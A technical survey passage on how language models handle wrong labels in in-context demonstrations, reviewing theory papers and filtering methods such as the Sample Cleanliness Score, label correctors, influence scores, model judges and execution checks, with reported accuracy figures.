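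A longer list can contain a more accurate answer. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, studied real data that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. To guarantee a candidate within distance ε of the true mean, the list needs a length of about

$$L = \exp\left(O\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

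They proved that no method can do substantially better. The length of the candidate list, L, does not depend on the number of dimensions, but it grows extremely fast as ε shrinks. With the unknown constant in the exponent set to 1 and α = 25%, the formula gives about 2,200 candidates for ε = 0.5 and more than 10⁸⁰ for ε = 0.1. The number of trusted points needed to choose among them grows only with log L/ε², which is about 31 for ε = 0.5, again ignoring constants.

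These results concern a single unknown quantity that all the real data shares. A pool of factual questions has no such quantity, so the results are easier to compare to answering one question at a time. Several sources may give a few candidate answers to a question, and when most of the sources are wrong, choosing between the answers requires more than a count of sources.

For in-context learning, the two obvious sources of outside information are the model's prior knowledge and a few trusted examples. LPR already uses the first, because perplexity reflects what the model learned in training. It can therefore favor a correct label even when wrong ones outnumber it, but only where the model's knowledge makes the correct label more likely.

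### How a simple transformer averages its examples

Other theoretical work studies what a model does with unfiltered noisy examples. Most of it analyzes linear transformers, simplified models without the softmax step that ordinary attention uses to turn scores into weights.

Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, analysed a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose inputs cluster around opposite points μ and −μ. From M examples, the model computes a vector v and uses it to predict the class of a new input x:

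$$v = \frac{y_1x_1 + \cdots + y_Mx_M}{M}, \qquad \text{predicted class} = \text{sign}(v^\top W x)$$

Here W is a matrix learned in training, and v is an average of the example inputs, each multiplied by its label. A correctly labelled example contributes μ on average, and one with a flipped label contributes −μ. If a share p of the labels is flipped, v is about (1 − 2p)μ. This is 0.6μ when 20% of the labels are flipped, 0.2μ at 40%, and zero at 50%. Above 50%, v points in the opposite direction from μ.

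Frei and Vardi proved that the model can classify well at any fixed noise level below 50%, given enough examples, a strong enough signal and enough training tasks. This holds even if the training tasks contain no flipped labels. The 50% threshold is real, but it arises because there are only two labels and all the examples share one rule.

They also found that the model can reproduce the flipped labels in its prompt and still classify new inputs almost as well as possible. They call this benign overfitting, and it occurs when inputs have many dimensions and the signal is fairly weak. When the model classifies an input that is already in the prompt, that example has a large effect on the average, so the model repeats its label. A new input is nearly unrelated to any one example, so the individual errors largely cancel. By the same logic, the model could repeat the wrong label when a query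 almost duplicates a mislabelled example, and TopK is designed to find near matches.

Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, tested the same kind of model with up to 40% of the labels flipped. They found benign overfitting in some settings and harmful overfitting in others, but did not test noise above the 50% threshold.

Tasks with more classes show a related pattern. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) changed 30% of the labels to random wrong classes. The transformer still learned essentially the same procedure as without noise, a form of classification based on class averages. Its accuracy was comparable to that of standard methods.

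However, wrong examples can do harm even when they make up less than 50% of the prompt. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) gave models 39 examples of a numerical function and asked for the next value. Adding random noise to just 10 of the 39 outputs clearly increased the error, wherever those 10 were in the prompt. A likely reason that numerical prediction is less tolerant than classification is that a classifier can be right as long as its average points in the right direction, whereas any shift in a numerical prediction adds to its error.

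### Mamba and examples with a visible warning sign

Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that updates a running state at each token instead of comparing that token with all earlier ones. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares a one-layer Mamba with a one-layer linear transformer on two-class tasks. Some examples are outliers, which have an extra pattern added to the input and may have a wrong label. The training data for both models includes outliers.

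The linear transformer's guarantee holds only if the share α of outliers is below 1/2. Near that point, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to α/(0.5 − α)². This factor is 40 when α is 40% and 180 when α is 45%. Mamba's requirement grows only with 1/(1 − α), which rises from 1.7 to 1.8 over the same range.

Mamba's advantage comes from a gate, a learned factor that reduces the weight of certain examples. After training with outliers, the gate gives almost no weight to examples that contain the extra pattern, so the correct examples can determine the answer even when they are a small minority. In tests on artificial data with 20 examples per prompt, Mamba's error stayed below 1% with almost 80% outliers, while the linear transformer's error was large when more than 50% of the examples were outliers.

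The guarantee holds only if outliers in a test prompt partly resemble those seen in training. If training and test prompts are the same length, outliers must also make up a smaller share of the test prompt than they did of the training prompts. The artificial test exceeded this limit, since only 60% of the training examples were outliers.

The gate also favours examples near the query, and an example's weight can halve with each step away from it. Position mattered when Li and colleagues trained small three-layer models on SST-2 film reviews, using the phrase "James Bond" to mark the outliers. With 75% outliers, Mamba scored 74.1% when they were farthest from the query and 72.0% when they were closest. The linear transformer scored 70.2% and 69.8% respectively, so it did not collapse even though the share of outliers was far above the limit of the one-layer guarantee.

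A visible pattern makes this problem much easier than LPR's. In Gao and colleagues' pools, an example with a wrong label has the same input as its correct version, so a gate trained to detect strange inputs would miss it. Results from real language models also give little reason to expect Mamba to resist ordinary wrong labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested Mamba2 (1.3 billion parameters) and Zamba2 (1.2 billion), a hybrid of Mamba and attention. Both gained only slightly from correct examples but did much worse when every example was wrong. Both could also learn consistently flipped labels, with learning curves like those of the other models.

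### How far these models are from text generation

The linear models can average their labels because the labels are numbers and all the examples follow one rule. Neither condition holds in most free-text tasks, where answers such as "tissues" and "Earth" can't be averaged. The linear models also start each task with no information about which input belongs to which class, whereas Llama-2-7B may be able to answer a question without any examples.

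The theory therefore fits sentiment classification best, and DeepSeek-R1's steep loss of accuracy once most labels were flipped is roughly what averaging predicts. Gao and colleagues list the lack of a theoretical account of noisy labels as a limitation of their work, and none of the models described here provides such an account for free text.

### Changing the attention temperature

One theoretical result has led to a test on noisy text. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* studies the attention temperature τ, the number by which a transformer divides its attention scores before applying softmax. This is separate from the sampling temperature. A higher τ spreads attention more evenly over the prompt instead of concentrating it on a few tokens.

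The paper analyses a simplified transformer that predicts numbers from examples of a linear rule, where noise means random amounts added to the labels. It derives the temperature that minimises the prediction error. In a basic case, this is approximately

$$\tau_{\text{opt}} \approx a + \frac{1}{l}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{b} + a\,d\right)$$

Here l is the prompt length, d is the number of dimensions in each input, σ² is the variance of the label noise, and a and b are the variances of the inputs and of the rule's coefficients. More noise raises the best temperature, but the effect is smaller in long prompts because random errors average out. With a = b = 1 and d = 50, increasing σ² from 0 to 50 raises the best temperature from 2 to 3 when l is 50, but only from 1.1 to 1.2 when l is 500.

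The formula does not apply directly to a full language model, so the researchers derived a rule of thumb from it that sets the temperature in proportion to the variance of the attention scores divided by their mean. They tested this on Llama-2-7B with SCIQ questions and relevant noise made by Gao and colleagues' procedure. They varied the number of examples in one test, with the noise ratio fixed at 60%, and the noise ratio in another, with six examples. Adjusting the temperature improved exact match in both tests, and the best temperature rose with the noise ratio, as the theory predicts.

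The method does not identify or remove wrong examples, so it does not need to assume that most are correct. It requires access to the model's internal computations, which rules out models available only through an online service. SCIQ supplies a passage with each question, so the gains may not extend to questions a model has to answer from memory.

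## Tests of filters that do not need a clean majority

A filter can work when most of the pool is wrong if it checks each label against something other than the rest of the pool, such as the model's own knowledge, a small set of trusted labels, a second model's judgment or the result of running code. *Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation* introduced the Sample Cleanliness Score, which relies on the model's knowledge and has the best results for generated text at high noise ratios.

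### How the score works

The calculation starts from the per-token loss L(y | x) on label y after question x. Because this loss separates correct from wrong labels poorly, Liang and colleagues correct it in two ways. They begin by dividing it by the loss on the same label with no question in front of it:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

The ratio R is the share of the label's unexpectedness that remains after the model has read the question. If R = 0.3, reading the question has removed 70% of it. Dividing by L(y) corrects for how familiar the label is. A model may find "Los Angeles, California" fairly likely even as a wrong answer, because the phrase is so common in ordinary text, and may find a rare name unlikely even when it is right. Liang and colleagues call this effect intrinsic bias.

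The ratio still varies with the subject, which they call extrinsic bias. When they used the small model Gemma-2B for scoring, correct answers to questions about dates had higher ratios on average than correct answers to questions about sports teams, and overlapped more with the wrong answers about teams. To correct for this, they attach 50 random labels to the same question, average the ratios of those labels, and divide the average by the example's own ratio:

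$$\text{Score}(x,y) = \frac{\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} R(x, y'_j)}{R(x,y)}$$

A label scores about 1 if it fits the question no better than a random label, and higher if it fits well. The numbers in this table are invented to show both corrections.

| Question and label | Loss after the question | Loss alone | Ratio | Average ratio of random labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the mother in a television series? "Tracy McConnell" (correct) | 3.0 | 10.0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.0 |
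| Where are the Redskins from? "Los Angeles, California" (wrong) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| A question about a date, with the correct date | 2.7 | 6.0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| A question about a sports team, with the wrong team | 3.6 | 8.0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.1 |

"Los Angeles, California" looks better than "Tracy McConnell" when judged by the loss after the question. The ratio reverses this order because the question about the series makes the rare name much more likely, while the question about the Redskins hardly changes how likely the common place name is. The date and the team have the same ratio, but only the date gets a high score, because random labels fit the date question much worse than the team question.

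None of these numbers depends on whether the other examples in the pool are correct. The random labels can come from a mostly wrong pool, because a label drawn at random will almost never answer the question anyway.

The random labels create a bias in favour of plausible errors. A wrong date fits a date question better than a random mix of names and places does, so it will tend to score above 1. Relevant noise should therefore be harder to find than irrelevant noise, as it was for LPR.

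### Dividing the pool into two groups

Liang and colleagues derive the cut-off for the score from the pool. They fit two bell curves to the scores of all the examples, using a standard algorithm that estimates the centre, width and size of each group. They treat the group with the lower average score as wrong. They then use the fitted curves to calculate each example's probability of belonging to that group, and the filter deletes examples whose probability exceeds a threshold, 50% by default. The retriever chooses demonstrations from the remaining examples.

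Suppose that the wrong group centres on a score of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correct group on 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If 80% of the pool is wrong, an example with a score of 1.6 has a 69% chance of being wrong, so the filter deletes it. If only 20% is wrong, the same example has a 12% chance of being wrong, so the filter keeps it. Because the method estimates the size of each group, it can work even when the wrong group is larger, but the two groups must be far enough apart for the curves to separate them.

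At 60% noise, results on NQ and SCIQ stayed about the same for thresholds from 40% to 90%. This suggests that few examples had scores between the two groups.

### Results up to 80% noise

The table gives exact-match scores with TopK. As in the earlier experiments, Llama-2-7B answered the questions, and it also scored the examples.

| Dataset | No noise: unfiltered | No noise: filtered | 80% irrelevant: unfiltered | 80% irrelevant: filtered | 80% relevant: unfiltered | 80% relevant: filtered |
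|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 17.40 | 16.33 | 5.33 | 15.40 | 7.33 | 13.80 |
| WebQ | 44.11 | 36.33 | 7.09 | 29.29 | 14.48 | 26.30 |
| SCIQ | 74.14 | 74.66 | 18.56 | 75.34 | 48.22 | 74.71 |
| SQuAD | 34.47 | 35.33 | 17.63 | 36.37 | 26.03 | 35.83 |

On SCIQ and SQuAD, filtering recovered all of the score lost to wrong labels, even with four wrong labels for every correct one. The filtered scores are slightly higher than those for an unfiltered clean pool, but SCIQ has only 580 test questions, so a difference of about one point could be chance. Across all datasets, retrievers, noise types and noise ratios, filtering raised the score in 95 of 96 noisy conditions and lowered it by 0.2 points in the other, on SQuAD.

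The paper's text understates its best result. It reports a gain of 37.94 points for SCIQ at 80% irrelevant noise, but its table shows that gain at 60%, where the score rose from 36.95 to 74.89. The table shows a gain of 56.78 points at 80%.

These scores imply a very accurate filter. Without filtering, SCIQ scores fall seven points at 20% irrelevant noise, so nearly all the examples that survived filtering at 80% noise must have been correct. For only 5% of the survivors to be wrong, the filter would have to pass correct examples 76 times as often as wrong ones. In Gao and colleagues' tests, LPR mostly performed like a filter that passes correct examples about twice as often as wrong ones. Liang and colleagues do not report how many wrong examples remained after filtering, which would show how accurate the new score is.

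Filtering recovered less on the datasets without passages. At 80% irrelevant noise, it recovered 83% of the loss on NQ and 60% on WebQ. Some of the shortfall on WebQ is unavoidable. Only about 250 of the 1,261 examples in its pool are still correct at that noise ratio, so even a perfect filter would leave TopK with few close matches. Random, which does not depend on close matches, scored 23.22 after filtering, slightly more than its 22.64 with a clean pool. With relevant noise it scored only 19.62 after filtering, so some plausible errors probably passed the filter.

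### The cost on a clean pool

On clean WebQ, filtering lowered the TopK score from 44.11 to 36.33 and the DPP score from 45.12 to 37.04, probably because the method always fits two curves and deletes the lower group, even if every label is correct. The Random score did not fall on the same pool, so the filter seems to have deleted many of the close matches that make TopK and DPP effective there. The choice of examples matters little on SCIQ and SQuAD, which would explain why deleting correct ones did no harm.

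With TopK at 20% noise, filtering raised the WebQ score by 2.8 points when the errors were irrelevant and by 0.3 when they were plausible. Interpolating between these results and those for the clean pool suggests that the filter starts to help on WebQ when about 15% to 20% of the labels are wrong. Liang and colleagues did not test noise ratios between 0% and 20%, where many real pools probably lie. If a user suspects only a few errors, it is worth first checking by hand whether the low-scoring group contains them.

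### Smaller scoring models

One model can score the examples while another answers the questions. Liang and colleagues kept Llama-2-7B for the answers and tried three other models for scoring, the smallest being GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters. At 60% irrelevant noise with TopK, the result on SCIQ was 75.00 whether GPT-Neo or Llama-2-7B scored the examples. On NQ, it was 15.00 with GPT-Neo and 15.70 with Llama-2-7B.

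For plausible errors on NQ, using the small model loses much of the filter's benefit, although they describe the loss as negligible. At 60% relevant noise, the result was 12.33 with no filter, 15.64 with Llama-2-7B's scores and 13.80 with GPT-Neo's, so using the smaller model lost more than half the gain. With DPP at 40% relevant noise, the result with GPT-Neo's scores was 14.07, the same as with no filter. NQ has no passages, so a scoring model has to know something about the answer to recognise a plausible error.

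Model size was not the only factor. Gemma-2B led to a score of 15.77 on NQ with TopK at 60% relevant noise, slightly better than the older, larger Llama-2-7B.

Scoring takes more computation than measuring perplexity once per example. With 50 random labels, each example needs 51 loss calculations, one for its own label and one for each random label placed after the question. That makes about half a million for the 10,000 examples in NQ. As with perplexity, each pool needs to be scored only once. Liang and colleagues report that each experiment took less than half an hour on one graphics processor, and that fewer random labels worked almost as well.

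### Errors that the score misses

The score works less well on long labels. In WebQ with 40% relevant noise, 36% of the wrong labels that the filter missed were longer than seven tokens, compared with 12% of those it caught. Liang and colleagues say this is because longer labels have more complex probability distributions, which can hide the difference between correct and wrong labels.

One of their examples suggests a simpler cause. The wrong label "Barney Stinson is the mother" repeats words from the question, so the question makes those words easy to predict and lowers the ratio. A wrong answer in a full sentence could then look better matched than a correct answer that gives only the name. The proposed remedies include normalising for length, but averaging per token would not help, because both losses are already divided by the same number of tokens, which cancels in the ratio.

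This weakness could matter a great deal for code, because database queries and shell commands usually have more than seven tokens and a plausible error may change only one. A query like the one that counted enrolment from kindergarten would score almost the same as the correct one. Liang and colleagues did not test on GeoQuery or NL2Bash.

The score can also reject true answers. If a model was not trained on a company's product names, a question about the products will not make the right name much more likely, so that name will score like a random one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may discard valid but unusual examples, particularly in specialised fields. As with LPR, the filter can also accept false answers that are popular misconceptions. The filter is therefore least dependable where the model lacks the relevant knowledge, which is often where demonstrations are most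 useful. Supplying passages that contain the answer reduces this problem.

The random labels came either from the pool itself or from other datasets, and the main results report whichever source scored better, which may have inflated them. For NQ and SCIQ at 40% and 60% noise, the paper also reports scores with labels from other datasets only. All 24 of these scores are within one point of the main results, so the choice probably added little there. But seven are higher than the main results, which should be the better of the two, so the two sets of figures cannot come from the same runs. The paper gives no similar comparison for WebQ or for 80% noise.

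The paper also lists a setting for the curve fitting that ranges from 4.0 for WebQ to 12.5 for SQuAD, without explaining what it does or how to choose it. If users have to tune it on examples with known labels, the method still needs some trusted data. Nobody outside the team seems to have published a test of the score, and the conflicting results for LPR show why an independent test is needed. Such a test should include naturally occurring errors, because all the wrong labels in these experiments were artificial.

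### Correcting labels with trusted data

A small set of checked examples can supply information that the pool lacks. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024) used such a set to train a label corrector in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*. They tested it on three classification datasets: MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing), SST-5 (film reviews rated on a five-point scale) and a collection of tweets that may contain hate speech. They treated 10% of the training data as trusted, which came to 367 examples for MRPC, 853 for SST-5 and 900 for the tweets.

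The corrector is a version of GPT-2 Large that reads ten demonstrations together and writes a corrected label for each. To train it, Kang and colleagues changed 10% to 50% of the labels in the trusted examples and had the model restore the originals. The corrected demonstrations then go into the prompt of a separate language model.

The table gives the accuracy of GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) with ten demonstrations chosen by similarity.

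| Dataset | No noise: uncorrected | No noise: corrected | 50% noise: uncorrected | 50% noise: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 70.3 | 71.1 | 52.5 | 67.4 |
| SST-5 | 35.6 | 36.6 | 26.4 | 36.2 |
| Hate speech | 65.7 | 64.2 | 50.3 | 64.0 |

Correction removed most or all of the loss and did little harm when the labels were already right. It also raised Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on hate speech across the noise ratios from 63.7% to 70.2%.

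At 50% noise, the labels in a two-class task carry no information. The corrector still produced the right label for 83.8% of the demonstrations in MRPC and 94.1% in the hate speech data, so it must have used the texts and what it had learned from the trusted examples. In principle, such a corrector could also handle a pool in which most labels are wrong, but Kang and colleagues did not test noise ratios above 50%.

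The corrector also introduces errors. On SST-5 with 10% noise, it reduced the share of correct labels from 90% to 67.3%, yet GPT-Neo's accuracy rose from 33.6% to 36.8%. The new errors may have been milder, such as "good" instead of "great", or the corrector may have labelled similar reviews more consistently. A higher final score therefore does not prove that the labels have become more accurate.

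Processing the demonstrations together seems to help. On MRPC with 50% noise and a different retriever, GPT-Neo scored 76.2% when the corrector processed all ten at once, 72.1% when it processed two at a time and 70.1% when it processed five at a time. Kang and colleagues did not report results for the most obvious alternative, using the trusted examples themselves as the pool. Several hundred correct examples may be enough for a simple task, in which case the other 90% of the data would add little.

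The method would be harder to use for free text, because a corrector would have to write the right answer instead of choosing it from a list. A model that could do this reliably might not need the examples, except to learn the format. For free text, a trusted set might be more useful for checking whether a filter's low-scoring group is actually wrong.

Checking labels by hand fixes only the labels that someone checks. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, auditing a tenth of the pool recovered about 1 of the 7.0 points that Jev had lost to 30% noise, close to the 0.7 points expected if the benefit were proportional to the share checked. A trained corrector or a filter can use a small set of checked examples to correct or screen the rest, though with less certainty about each one.

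### Influence scores and gradients

Trusted data can also show which examples help a model answer correctly. *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* scores each example by estimating how the error on a set of validation questions would change if the example had slightly more weight in training. The estimates come from RoBERTa, a small model trained on the noisy pool, and Llama-2-13B then performs the task with the chosen demonstrations. The validation labels need to be reliable because every score depends on them.

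The experiments used four two-class tasks with 20% of the labels flipped. Among the 100 examples with the most suspect influence scores, between 54% and 96% were mislabeled, depending on the task and the way of calculating influence. Deleting the worst-scoring tenth of the pool did not improve average accuracy, which was 74.1% when a retriever chose examples by similarity alone and just under 74% after deletion. Average accuracy rose to about 77% when the retriever gave influence and similarity equal weight.

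The researchers suggest that deletion removed examples that were useful despite their wrong labels. It may also have removed too few examples. Even if all of them had been wrong, the noise ratio would have fallen only from 20% to 11%. The highest ratio they tested was 30%, on MRPC, where the best combination scored 76.0% and similarity alone scored at most 70.6%. Most labels were correct in all these tests, so the tests do not show how well the method would work without a clean majority.

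*DemoShapley* (2024) instead values a demonstration by its average contribution to the model's performance across many prompts, and uses low values to find mislabelled examples. Influence scores did better than this method on Adult, a dataset for predicting income from census records, so the best measure may depend on the task.

A more recent method looks for wrong labels after a model has learned them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers until they reproduced 99% to 100% of the wrong labels in their training data. By then, the loss on a wrong label is too small to distinguish it from a correct one. The researchers instead used each example's gradient, which shows how training on that example would change each of the model's weights. They compared the gradient's pattern, ignoring its overall size, with the average pattern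 for each class. They flagged an example if it fitted another class better after relabelling.

The highest noise ratio was about 58%, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The method flagged 54.8% of its examples, and across the main datasets at least 93% of the flagged examples were wrong on average. It flagged at most 1% of a clean dataset. The method does not have to divide a clean pool into a good and a bad group, as fitting two bell curves does.

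This method can work without a clean majority, but it still needs the correct examples to form the largest group within each class. If 58% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over nine other classes, 42% of the pictures labelled "cat" are cats and each other class accounts for 6% or 7%, so the average pattern for "cat" still reflects cats. Errors that favour one similar class are harder to find. In a test with 1,000 classes, the method caught 97% of the errors that named a random species, but only 49% of those that named a related one. The experiments covered images and text classification, not demonstrations in prompts. Most free-text pools have no classes to average over, so the method cannot be applied to them directly.

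### Model judges

A language model can also judge whether a question and its label match without looking at the rest of the pool. *DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and discarded every pair that scored below 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as badly formed. It also shrank one dataset from 425 pairs to 313 and another from 2,269 to 1,554. The filter was meant to clean test questions, and a badly formed pair may still have a correct answer, so the result is only a rough guide to how well a judge would filter demonstrations.

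Even so, a judge that ignores the majority may fail in a very noisy pool. Suppose a judge rejects 71% of wrong examples and 20% of correct ones. If 20% of the pool is wrong, about 8% of the examples left after filtering are wrong. If 80% of the pool is wrong, 59% of the remaining examples are wrong at the same rejection rates.

In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, most of the runs in EHRAgent's memory were wrong by the end, even though a model had judged each one before it was stored. A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the labels, especially if both come from the same model family.

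Removing errors from a prompt can be effective when the filter finds them. *Contextual Drag* (2026) put one wrong attempt at a competition mathematics problem into the prompt. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 66.3% without the attempt and 43.8% with it. Filtering brought accuracy back to 63.8%, and revising the attempt raised it to 80.0%. For Nemotron-32B, filtering restored the full 84% accuracy, but revision reached only 74.4%. The wrong text was an attempt at the same problem, not a demonstration, so these figures do not measure how well a filter would clean a pool of examples.

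### Checks that run the code

When labels are code, a filter can check each one by running it, without relying on a model. A query that names a nonexistent table will fail, however many other examples contain the same mistake. This check would catch most irrelevant noise in a dataset like GeoQuery, where the wrong labels are often not queries.

Queries with plausible errors often run without problems. *Self-Refining Prompt Induction for Streaming Text-to-SQL* (2026) improved the prompts for a database system, and the share of generated queries that the system accepted rose from 78.3% with the starting prompt to 94.2% with one of the improved ones. The paper warns that acceptance is a weak sign of correctness, because a query can run and still answer the wrong question. The benchmark query with longitude and latitude swapped has this kind of error.

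A stronger check compares the result with what the task requires. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) describes an agent memory that stores a correction only if it improves the outcome in a test. If a question asks for people aged at least 18 and the agent's query selects those older than 18, the system tries the corrected condition on the same data. If a checker confirms the improvement, the system saves the correction with a note that the boundary value is included. This can keep a common mistake out of the memory, but the checker needs a criterion for a better result. For a pool of unanswered business questions, someone would first have to supply the expected results.

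An agent that knows whether each run succeeded can also choose which runs to keep. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tested this on ALFWorld, in a condition where 75% of new memory entries were failed attempts at the same tasks. Adding these failures reduced the share of useful records among the top five retrieved from 20.2% to 12.4% in a memory that kept everything, but only from 16.9% to 16.6% with the best selective rule tested. The memory that kept everything returned the records most similar to the query, but many were failures, because a failed attempt at a task closely resembles a successful one.

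The benefit for the agent's success rate is less certain. With the selective rule, the agent completed ten tasks it had failed without a memory, and failed one it had completed without a memory. But the uncertainty ranges for the different limited memories overlapped, so the experiment does not establish which rule leads to the most successes. The researchers created the 75% noise ratio deliberately and do not claim it is normal for ALFWorld.
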